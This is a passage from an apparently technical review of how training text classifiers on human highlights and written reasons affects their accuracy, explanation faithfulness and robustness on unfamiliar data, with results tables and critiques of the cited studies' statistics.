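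The same highlights can also suit one model better than another. Carton and colleagues tested a recurrent network, RoBERTa and two simple classifiers that ignore word order. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets the highlights alone preserved its predictions less well than those of the simple classifiers. A stronger model may make more use of the words around the evidence, so training it to disregard them could do more harm.

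Some highlights look better than they are because of the label the model gives by default. In a dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia, annotators marked the attacks, so harmless comments have few or no marked words. The classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text, which gives an empty highlight almost perfect sufficiency. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the highlight with an empty text. In terms of the model's confidence m, their corrected score is

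normalised sufficiency = (m(r alone) − m(empty text)) / (m(x) − m(empty text))

and they limit it to the range from 0 to 1, with 1 the best. Suppose confidence in "no attack" is 0.95 on the full comment, 0.93 on the highlight and 0.92 on an empty text. The uncorrected drop is only 0.02, but the normalised score is 0.01/0.03, or 0.33, because most of the confidence was there without any words at all.

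The share of words marked can also reveal the label. Carton and colleagues found that annotators marked nearly 40% of the words in e-SNLI's entailment pairs but 16% in its neutral pairs. An extractor that learns to imitate these proportions may learn the marking rules along with the evidence.

Three annotators marked each HateXplain post, and they agreed moderately on which words to mark (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Kamp and colleagues compared the union of the annotators' marks with the intersection. The union gave equal or larger percentage gains for all four models, so they concluded that including disputed words helps.

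Their absolute scores do not support this. The two versions contain the same number of posts with the same majority labels, so models trained without highlights should score about the same on both. But without highlights, ModernBERT's F1 was 0.50 in the union version and 0.55 in the intersection version, and Pythia's was 0.58 and 0.62. The union's larger gains started from lower scores. Multiplying each starting score by its gain gives final scores that are nearly equal for BERT and GPT-Neo, and slightly higher with the intersection for ModernBERT and Pythia.

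Muscato and colleagues compared more ways of combining annotators, on HateXplain and on a Portuguese dataset with two annotators per comment. They used two training methods. One supervises an attention head, as Eilertsen and colleagues did. The other first trains the model to predict hidden parts of the human highlights and then trains it to classify the text. These are the macro F1 scores for classification:

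| Highlights used in training | English, supervised attention | English, two stages | Portuguese, supervised attention | Portuguese, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| Union | 0.662 | 0.681 | 0.897 | 0.899 |
| Random sample | 0.659 | – | 0.904 | – |
| Graded by agreement, best result | 0.678 | 0.687 | 0.909 | 0.918 |

The union did worse than the majority vote in all four comparisons, though by less than a point in Portuguese. Graded highlights, which weight each word by how many people marked it, did slightly worse than the majority vote in English and slightly better in Portuguese. The models trained on graded highlights also used graded labels, so the highlights may not have caused either difference. The choice of loss made a much larger difference with the two-stage method in Portuguese, where graded highlights led to an F1 of 0.918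 with one loss and 0.697 with another.

The random sample probably came from the words that annotators had marked, which would make it a poor control because its marks would still contain information. Muscato and colleagues describe it only as randomly sampled tokens, but the English model trained on it matched the majority highlights with a token F1 of 0.635, nearly as high as the 0.651 of the model trained on the majority highlights. Words drawn from the whole post would be very unlikely to produce such a close match. Muscato and colleagues also list no results for the same models without highlights, so it is unclear whether any of these highlights improved classification.

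Accuracy against the majority label may also be the wrong measure when annotators disagree about the label. Muscato and colleagues therefore scored how closely the model's confidence in each label matched the proportion of annotators who chose it. With supervised attention in English, the score was 0.644 for the model trained on majority highlights and 0.692 for the model trained on the union of annotators' highlights, although both learned from majority labels. In Portuguese, where annotators agreed more about the labels, the two scores were identical. Disputed words may help a model represent disagreement without helping it predict the majority label, but all these results come from a single random seed.

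### Larger generative models

None of the experiments above trained a large generative model on human highlights. Kamp and colleagues' largest model has 160 million parameters, and Muscato and colleagues used only BERT-sized encoders so that they could compare their results with earlier ones. A larger model may already identify the words that matter, in which case Hase and Bansal's argument implies that highlights would add less, but it may also be better at using them.

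Some related work with larger models does not use human highlights. Kamp and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2023) and Bhan and colleagues (2024), who improved models such as Mistral-7B by adding explanations from attribution methods to the prompt. They also cite Xie and colleagues (2024), who trained the attention of models including Llama-2-7b to produce explanations that do well on measures such as sufficiency.

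In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used human reasons written as free text rather than highlights. They trained generative reward models, which read two chatbot responses, list reasons for preferring one and then give a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to train chatbots. Experts compared pairs of responses and wrote comments giving their reasons, which GPT-5 split into checklists of separate points.

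In one comparison, a user asks for advertisements of under 100 characters telling people to play a game called Tips in advance to relieve stress. The human checklist has four points: response A leaves out the game's name, uses hashtags and exceeds the limit, while response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, preferred B, as the expert had. But o3's reasons matched three of the four points, while o3-mini's matched none and cited B's emojis and labels as strengths. Highlights could not express some of these points, such as the missing name, because a person can only mark text that is present.

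Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for its reasons only when its verdict was right. Rewarding reasons alone did not work because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons. A second language model matched the reasons to the human points, and the reward was higher when the matching reasons came early in the list. For example, if the first and third of three reasons match two of four human points, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42.

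| Model | Reward | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% |

These gains are larger than most of those from highlights, perhaps because of two differences in method. The human reasons contain information that the verdict doesn't, such as the fact that a response exceeds a limit. The model also writes its reasons before its verdict, so it can use them to reach the verdict, whereas a classifier can match a highlight with one attention head and decide without using that head. Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of human points that the model's reasons matched from 25% to 21%, while training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%.

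During training, the two versions chose the response people preferred about equally often. But the version that learned from reasons did better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, whose comparisons come from outside the training data.

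## Results on unfamiliar test data

On unfamiliar text, highlight supervision could make the task model more accurate. It could also help an extractor explain the model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are right.

### Unseen datasets

Joshi and colleagues ran the broadest test of accuracy. They trained BigBird with explanation regularisation on either SST film reviews or e-SNLI, then tested it on other datasets without further training. They tested the sentiment classifiers on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews (Movies), and the inference classifiers on MNLI pairs.

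The importance scores came from attention, input times gradient or UNIREX's extractor, and each was paired with six highlight losses. The table compares some of the 18 combinations with an ordinary classifier. Results are averages over three training runs, with macro F1 for e-SNLI and MNLI and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Importance scores | Highlight loss | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Movies | e-SNLI | MNLI |
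|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 94.22 | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 | 76.18 | 46.15 |
| Attention | Mean absolute error | 93.89 | 92.18 | 94.75 | 96.17 | 76.94 | 50.26 |
| Attention | Order loss | 94.92 | 91.45 | 93.90 | 95.50 | 76.76 | 50.66 |
| Input times gradient | Mean absolute error | 94.11 | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 | 78.77 | 52.41 |
| Input times gradient | Order loss | 94.37 | 89.47 | 87.95 | 84.50 | 79.11 | 55.26 |
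| UNIREX | Mean absolute error | 94.65 | 90.15 | 92.07 | 94.50 | 73.28 | 44.23 |
| UNIREX | Binary cross-entropy | 94.05 | 86.37 | 83.55 | 74.67 | 69.05 | 40.94 |

Supervised attention beat the ordinary classifier on all four unseen datasets with every loss. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on Amazon, 1.8 to 2.7 on Yelp, 5.0 to 6.8 on Movies and about 2.5 to 5 on MNLI. Accuracy on SST hardly changed. With input times gradient, the choice of loss mattered much more. The order loss cut accuracy on Movies by five points but produced the largest gain on MNLI.

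Joshi and colleagues suggest that mean absolute error works well for sentiment because it is neither too strict nor too loose. They argue that the order loss is too loose because it falls to zero even when marked words score barely higher than unmarked ones. This explanation is weak because they also list mean absolute error among the losses that heavily penalise any deviation from the highlight, and because the order loss does best on MNLI.

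The paper describes many of the gains on unseen data as statistically significant, using a one-sided Welch's t-test at the 5% level. When the test is recomputed from the published averages and standard deviations, none of the sentiment gains on Amazon, Yelp or Movies is significant, because the ordinary classifier's results varied so much across its three runs (the standard deviation on Movies is 6.8 points). Several gains on MNLI are significant. The paper also states that no model improved significantly on familiar data, but in the recomputed test five of the six input-times-gradient gains on e-SNLI itself are significant, with F1 rising by 2.6 to 2.9 points.

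*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Stacey, Belinkov and Rei, 2021) also reports gains on both familiar and unfamiliar inference data. The researchers supervised attention, but took the important words from people's written explanations instead of highlights. For neutral pairs, these explanations can mention words from the premise, which e-SNLI's rules prevented annotators from highlighting. After training, the models paid more attention to the premise and less to punctuation. This is encouraging because a model has to use the premise to compare the two sentences, but more attention to a word doesn't establish that the decision depends on it.

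### Edited and artificial texts

Researchers built one contrast set by making small edits to MNLI pairs. In an example given by Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, the original hypothesis, "That is not immigration", follows from a premise that says much the same. Changing the tenses turns the premise into "Yeah well that wasn't immigration" and the hypothesis into "That won't be immigration", and the correct label changes to neutral.

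Joshi and colleagues used this contrast set and another based on IMDB film reviews. Besides accuracy, they measured consistency, the percentage of originals that the classifier labels correctly along with all their edited versions. On IMDB, the ordinary classifier's consistency was 73.9%, and supervised attention raised it to between 78.5% and 81.8%, depending on the loss. Accuracy on the unedited reviews also rose by about three points, which explains part of the improvement in consistency.

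On the inference pairs, supervised attention raised accuracy on the edited versions from 43.7% to between 50.6% and 56.4%. Consistency, the share of cases where a classifier gets an original and its variants all right, barely changed. It was 16.8% without highlights and 16.7% to 19.3% with them. This gives little reason to think the classifiers had learned the rule that separates the labels.

The published accuracies for the unedited inference pairs are also unreliable. For the ordinary classifier and five of the six input-times-gradient models, they are identical to the MNLI macro F1 scores, including the standard deviations. This is probably a copying error.

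Functional tests each check one ability, using artificial texts built from templates. Joshi and colleagues sort them into four groups: changes to vocabulary, surface changes such as typing errors, changes to logic, and changes to names or numbers. Averaged over the groups, input times gradient made fewer mistakes than the ordinary classifier, UNIREX made more, and supervised attention had mixed results.

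Some of the inference tests gave odd results that the averages don't show. When the edit negated the hypothesis, the ordinary classifier failed on 51% of pairs, while the one trained using input times gradient with mean absolute error failed on only 10%. When the edit negated the premise, their failure rates were 99.9% and 92%. A classifier that compared the sentences should handle negation in either one. These results fit a classifier that treats a negative word in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction, a known shortcut in SNLI. When the edit replaced a name in the hypothesis, all five losses in the detailed results increased the failure rate, from 77% to between 80% and 96%. The failure rates on several of these tests varied by 20 percentage points or more between runs.

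### Word lists, small samples and annotation time

If highlights improve accuracy because people are good at judging which words matter in each text, careful highlights should improve it more than crude ones. Joshi and colleagues compared SST highlights with their list of about 170,000 sentiment words. The list includes at least one word from 93% of the training reviews.

The word list did almost as well as the highlights. With input times gradient and mean absolute error, accuracy with the list was 92.02% on Amazon, 94.10% on Yelp and 95.83% on Movies, compared with 92.02%, 94.55% and 95.50% with the highlights. On the IMDB contrast set, consistency was higher with the list (83.5%) than with the highlights (81.5%). The published figure for the list is the same for input times gradient and attention, including the standard deviation, so one of them may be a mistake. The list was less useful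 in the functional tests, where only one of the models trained on it made fewer mistakes than the ordinary classifier.

They also varied how many reviews had highlights, again using input times gradient and mean absolute error. In some runs they chose the reviews at random, and in others they chose those in which an ordinary classifier's highest importance scores were lowest, which roughly means reviews without a few dominant words.

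| Reviews with highlights | How chosen | Amazon | Yelp | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 90.72 | 92.07 | 89.83 |
| 5% | At random | 91.57 | 93.36 | 92.39 |
| 15% | At random | 90.06 | 90.81 | 86.22 |
| 50% | At random | 90.28 | 91.85 | 89.78 |
| 5% | Low importance scores | 92.42 | 94.28 | 96.50 |
| 15% | Low importance scores | 91.15 | 94.00 | 95.33 |
| 50% | Low importance scores | 90.60 | 92.72 | 93.50 |
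| 100% | – | 92.02 | 94.55 | 95.50 |

When the reviews to highlight were chosen at random, highlighting 5% of them helped, highlighting 15% hurt, and highlighting half made almost no difference. A model that was gradually learning from people which words matter should not show this pattern. Joshi and colleagues call the advantage of highlighting 5% of the reviews counterintuitive and do not explain it.

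Repeated reviews may be part of the reason. At least a third of every training batch had to have highlights, so when only 5% of reviews were highlighted, the classifier saw those reviews many times. This changed how often it saw each text and label, regardless of the highlights. When half the reviews were highlighted, an ordinary batch already met the requirement, so little repetition was needed. Training a classifier on the same repeated reviews without the highlight loss would have separated the effect of repetition from that of the highlights.

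Another experiment compared the value of highlights and labels for the same annotation time. Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to highlight one whose label they knew, and 263 seconds to do both. Joshi and colleagues started with 1,000 labelled reviews and used these times to calculate how many more annotations would fit in each time budget. The table shows consistency on the IMDB contrast set, which was 71.8% with no extra annotation.

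| Extra annotation time | Labels for new reviews | Highlights for existing reviews | Both for new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 68.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| 5 hours | 71.6% | 72.4% | 74.5% |
| 24 hours | 71.6% | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| 48 hours | 77.1% | 73.4% | 78.7% |

From these results and similar ones on the unseen datasets, the paper concludes that annotators should highlight when they have little time and label when they have a lot. On the unseen datasets, half an hour of highlighting helped about as much as a day of labelling. But an annotator can highlight only five reviews in ten minutes and 16 in half an hour. Five highlighted reviews among 1,000 are unlikely to teach a classifier much, and the two-point gain in consistency is small compared with the starting model's standard deviation of 6.8 points.

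The advantage of labels at 48 hours is more believable because that budget more than doubles the number of labelled reviews. However, the highlight results for 24 and 48 hours are identical, even though 24 hours is enough time to highlight only 783 of the 1,000 existing reviews and 48 hours is enough for all of them. The 48-hour highlight results may therefore not come from separate training runs.

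### A small loss of accuracy with REFER

In the abstract of the REFER paper, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini claim significantly better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data, but their detailed comparison contradicts this. They trained REFER on e-SNLI with and without what they call explanation regularisation, and tested both versions on e-SNLI, MNLI, HANS and two contrast sets. They also used the 50 MNLI pairs they had highlighted themselves. Each cell gives the score without regularisation, then with it.

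| Test data | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.47 → 90.33 | 0.243 → 0.329 | 0.205 → 0.059 |
| MNLI | 74.65 → 74.10 | 0.212 → 0.310 | 0.206 → 0.109 |
| HANS | 67.09 → 66.06 | 0.272 → 0.320 | 0.305 → 0.071 |
| Edited MNLI pairs, label changed | 82.66 → 82.11 | 0.210 → 0.321 | 0.226 → 0.091 |
| Edited MNLI pairs, label unchanged | 88.72 → 88.37 | 0.249 → 0.329 | 0.201 → 0.050 |
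| 50 highlighted MNLI pairs | 76.00 → 78.00 | 0.224 → 0.315 | 0.249 → 0.100 |

Accuracy fell on every dataset except the set of 50 pairs, where it rose by two percentage points, or one more correct answer. The falls were small, between 0.1 and 1.0 points, and could also be due to chance, since the results include no measure of variation between runs. They still rule out a gain on MNLI like the one Joshi and colleagues found, unless a run went badly wrong.

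"Regularisation" probably means using both the highlight loss and the faithfulness loss. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini don't define the term, but the regularised model's sufficiency on e-SNLI (0.059) is much closer to REFER's main result with both losses (0.040) than to its result with highlights alone (0.177). Its macro F1 is also closer to the result with both losses. The comparison therefore tests the two losses together, and an improvement could come from either.

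The HANS accuracy of 67% is hard to interpret because the macro F1 is only 28.6. If the F1 score averages over all three inference labels but nearly all the test pairs share one label, an accuracy of 67% would give that label an F1 of about 80 and the other two zero, for an average of about 27. This is close to the published score, so the pairs may come from a part of HANS where one label is much more common than the others. A classifier could score well on such a set by preferring the common label, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of whether it still used the shortcuts that HANS is designed to detect. Separate scores for pairs on which each shortcut works and pairs on which it fails would show whether it did.

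The contrast sets were also not a hard test for REFER. Without regularisation, REFER was 8 to 14 points more accurate on the edited pairs than on MNLI itself. Edits that follow fixed grammatical patterns probably produce easier pairs than a typical sample of MNLI, and when accuracy is already high, training on highlights has less room to improve it.

### Whether explanations carry over

REFER's explanations held up better than its accuracy. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency improved on all the unfamiliar datasets. On MNLI, sufficiency fell from 0.206 to 0.109 (lower is better), and comprehensiveness rose from 0.212 to 0.310, nearly its level on e-SNLI. Because the regularised model was almost certainly trained on these two quantities, these results mainly show that the effect of the faithfulness loss carries over to new text. They don't isolate the contribution of highlights.

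Highlights probably contributed more to plausibility. On the 50 MNLI pairs, token F1 was 0.20 without regularisation and 0.62 with it, compared with 0.25 and 0.79 on e-SNLI. The faithfulness loss may account for part of the increase, since it raised token F1 on e-SNLI to 0.44 without highlights. The rest of the increase suggests that an extractor can apply what it learned from photo captions to more varied English.

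The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.87 on e-SNLI to 0.45 on the MNLI pairs, so the extractor seems to have become much worse at ranking the right words first, although Ghasemi Madani and Minervini call its plausibility on the two datasets comparable. The MNLI annotations also followed e-SNLI's rule of marking only the hypothesis in neutral pairs. An extractor that had learned this rule would score higher because of it, and might agree less with annotators who worked without the rule.

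Chan and colleagues separated the effects of the two losses more cleanly. They trained UNIREX on SST and tested it, without further training, on Yelp and Amazon reviews, then on hate speech, offensive language and irony. The table gives results for the Dual LM, first with highlights alone and then with both losses. The task score is accuracy for reviews and F1 for the other tasks.

| Test data | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Task score |
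|---|---|---|---|
| SST (familiar) | 0.142 → 0.319 | 0.255 → 0.167 | 94.86 → 93.81 |
| Yelp | 0.138 → 0.265 | 0.143 → 0.097 | 93.33 → 92.37 |
| Amazon | 0.142 → 0.232 | 0.158 → 0.098 | 90.92 → 89.35 |
| Hate speech (Stormfront) | 0.122 → 0.167 | 0.246 → 0.115 | 10.10 → 10.37 |
| Offensive language (OffenseEval) | 0.112 → 0.140 | 0.214 → 0.087 | 33.67 → 35.52 |
| Irony (SemEval 2018) | 0.140 → 0.149 | 0.252 → 0.102 | 27.78 → 31.97 |

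The sufficiency results support Chan and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness from UNIREX training doesn't depend on the dataset or task, but the comprehensiveness results don't. The faithfulness loss improves comprehensiveness by 0.177 on SST, and this benefit shrinks as the test data become less like SST, to 0.127 on Yelp, 0.090 on Amazon and only 0.009 on irony. When the model is trained with both losses, removing the selected words from an irony post lowers its confidence hardly more than when it is trained on highlights alone.

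The difference may arise because the faithfulness loss trains the model to stay confident on fragments of text. This would improve sufficiency on any kind of text, even if the selected words were not especially important. Comprehensiveness can improve only if the model becomes less confident when those words are removed, and this seems to depend more on which words appeared in the training data.

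The model had only learned to recognise positive and negative film reviews, so its answers on the last three tasks were still, in effect, judgements of sentiment. The low scores on those tasks therefore show how well UNIREX explains a sentiment model on unusual text, not whether it gives faithful explanations of a hate speech or irony classifier. Chan and colleagues didn't measure plausibility on any of the unseen datasets.

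Training on highlights without the faithfulness loss also worked reasonably well on unseen reviews. On Yelp, the words the Dual LM selected had a comprehensiveness of 0.138 and a sufficiency of 0.143, compared with 0.069 and 0.219 for integrated gradients. The results on Amazon were similar, but on the other three tasks the two methods were about equal. The words people mark in film reviews are often general terms of praise or criticism, which an ordinary sentiment classifier would also use in a restaurant review. However, the comparison favours the extractor because integrated gradients again used only three passes.

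### Why the accuracy results disagree

Joshi et al. and Ghasemi Madani and Minervini trained the same type of encoder on e-SNLI, but their baseline scores differed widely. Without highlights, the classifiers in Joshi et al. had a macro F1 of 76 on e-SNLI and 46 on MNLI. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's REFER scored 90 and 75 without regularisation. The best regularised model in Joshi et al. reached 55 on MNLI, still almost 20 points below unregularised REFER. Highlights may have compensated for a problem in the training of the weaker classifiers. A classifier that already scores 90 on e-SNLI may have little to gain from the same highlights.

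The studies also supervised different parts of the system. Explanation regularisation changes the task model directly, whereas in REFER the highlights probably affect it only through the faithfulness loss. Highlights should therefore have a smaller effect on accuracy in REFER, whether good or bad.

A shared encoder may reduce accuracy particularly on unfamiliar text. In Chan and colleagues' tests, the Shared LM with both losses was about as accurate as the Dual LM on SST, but it scored 86.6% on Yelp against the Dual LM's 92.4%, and 81.8% on Amazon against 89.4%. When Joshi and colleagues trained UNIREX without its faithfulness loss, its F1 on e-SNLI fell by 1.5 to 7.1 points, whichever of the six highlight losses was used, so these models probably shared an encoder too. The missing faithfulness loss is unlikely to fully explain the drop, since the Shared LM lost accuracy on Yelp and Amazon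 even with that loss.

The faithfulness loss may itself reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data. Chan and colleagues also trained task models to depend on randomly chosen words, or on words chosen by integrated gradients, without using any highlights. These models kept their accuracy on SST but scored only 86.3% and 83.9% on Yelp, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary classifier. The Dual LM with both losses, which learned to depend on words like those people mark, scored 92.4%. Human highlights may therefore prevent some of the damage a faithfulness loss can do. This reading is tentative because the accuracy of the model trained with integrated gradients varied by 13 points between runs, and highlights didn't protect the Shared LM.

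Sentiment classification and inference also differ in what a classifier must learn. Words of praise or criticism usually mean the same thing in reviews of films and appliances, so a list of them is useful almost everywhere, but a classifier can't use such a list to determine how two sentences relate. A loss that works well for one task may therefore not work well for the other. The order loss with input times gradient was the worst choice for Movies (sentiment) and the best for MNLI (inference).

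How researchers choose a final model adds to the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues decided when to stop training using the sum of the task loss and the highlight loss on familiar validation data. The ordinary classifier had no highlight loss, so its training could stop at a different point for reasons unrelated to what people marked. Chan and colleagues chose settings by a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, with accuracy counting for a third. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also weighed all three. Settings chosen this way may improve the explanations but make the predictions somewhat less accurate.

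Scores on familiar data are a poor guide to choosing between these losses. On the SST test set, the order loss with input times gradient scored slightly higher than mean absolute error (94.4% against 94.1%), but on Movies it scored 11 points lower.

### Better evidence or fewer bad runs

The gains that Joshi and colleagues found could mean that regularised classifiers rely on better words, or that the extra loss prevents some training runs from going wrong, whichever words it favours. Either effect would raise the average on unfamiliar data, but only the first would support the idea that classifiers benefit from human reasons.

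For sentiment, much of the gain seems to come from having fewer bad runs. The ordinary classifier averaged 89.8% on Movies with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which is what two runs at about 94% and one at 82% would produce. If so, replacing the bad run with a normal one would raise the average to 94% and cut supervised attention's lead from five to seven points to one to three. Supervised attention also reduced the standard deviation to 2 points or less with every loss. The success of word lists and of 5% samples fits this explanation, since neither needs careful human judgement about each review. Ferreira and colleagues, with 15 runs per method, likewise found that gains on unseen reviews came largely from fewer poor runs and didn't correspond to plausibility.

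Bad runs cannot explain the MNLI results in the same way. The ordinary classifier averaged 46.2 over three runs with a standard deviation of 4.4, so none of those runs can have scored much above 52. Models trained with input times gradient averaged between 52.4 and 55.3 with five of the six losses. Highlights, or at least the extra loss, must therefore have improved typical runs as well. But these models were also better on e-SNLI, and all of them were weak compared with REFER. The improvement may reflect better training in general rather than a special advantage on data where shortcuts fail.

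The clearest case for better evidence comes from a hate speech experiment in which Joshi and colleagues knew the shortcut in advance. Classifiers often label a post hateful merely because it contains a group name such as "Muslim" or "gay". Joshi and colleagues therefore used an inverted highlight, which marked a list of group names as unimportant and every other word as important. They trained classifiers on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using input times gradient, and tested them on posts from Twitter and Gab.

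To measure reliance on the names, they compared the share of harmless posts wrongly labelled hateful among posts containing each name with the share among all posts. They then added up the sizes of these differences. A lower total means that the names affect the errors less.

| Highlight loss | Total difference, Stormfront | Total difference, Gab | Accuracy on Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.09 | 89.4% |
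| Mean squared error | 2.18 | 1.50 | 88.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 1.39 | 1.43 | 88.1% |
| Huber loss | 1.90 | 1.84 | 87.8% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.87 | 1.36 | 89.0% |
| Order loss | 0.56 | 0.59 | 92.8% |

The order loss roughly halved the total on both sites. On Gab, accuracy also rose by more than three points, so a gain on unfamiliar data came with less reliance on words that researchers had good reason to distrust. On Twitter, where the total fell from 1.64 to 0.92, accuracy rose by less than a point.

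The other four losses made the problem worse on all three datasets, although they used the same list. The formulas suggest why. In a post of 20 words with one group name, mean absolute error gives the name a target of 0 and the other 19 words a target of 1. The model can therefore greatly reduce this loss by raising the scores of the ordinary words, without changing the name's score. The order loss, by contrast, reaches zero only when every other word scores at least as high as the name, so every part of it depends on the name's score.

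The experiment used a word list instead of highlights in individual texts, and there is no comparable experiment on natural language inference. The closest result is from Kamp and colleagues' study, in which BERT improved on new argument topics but the other three models did not.
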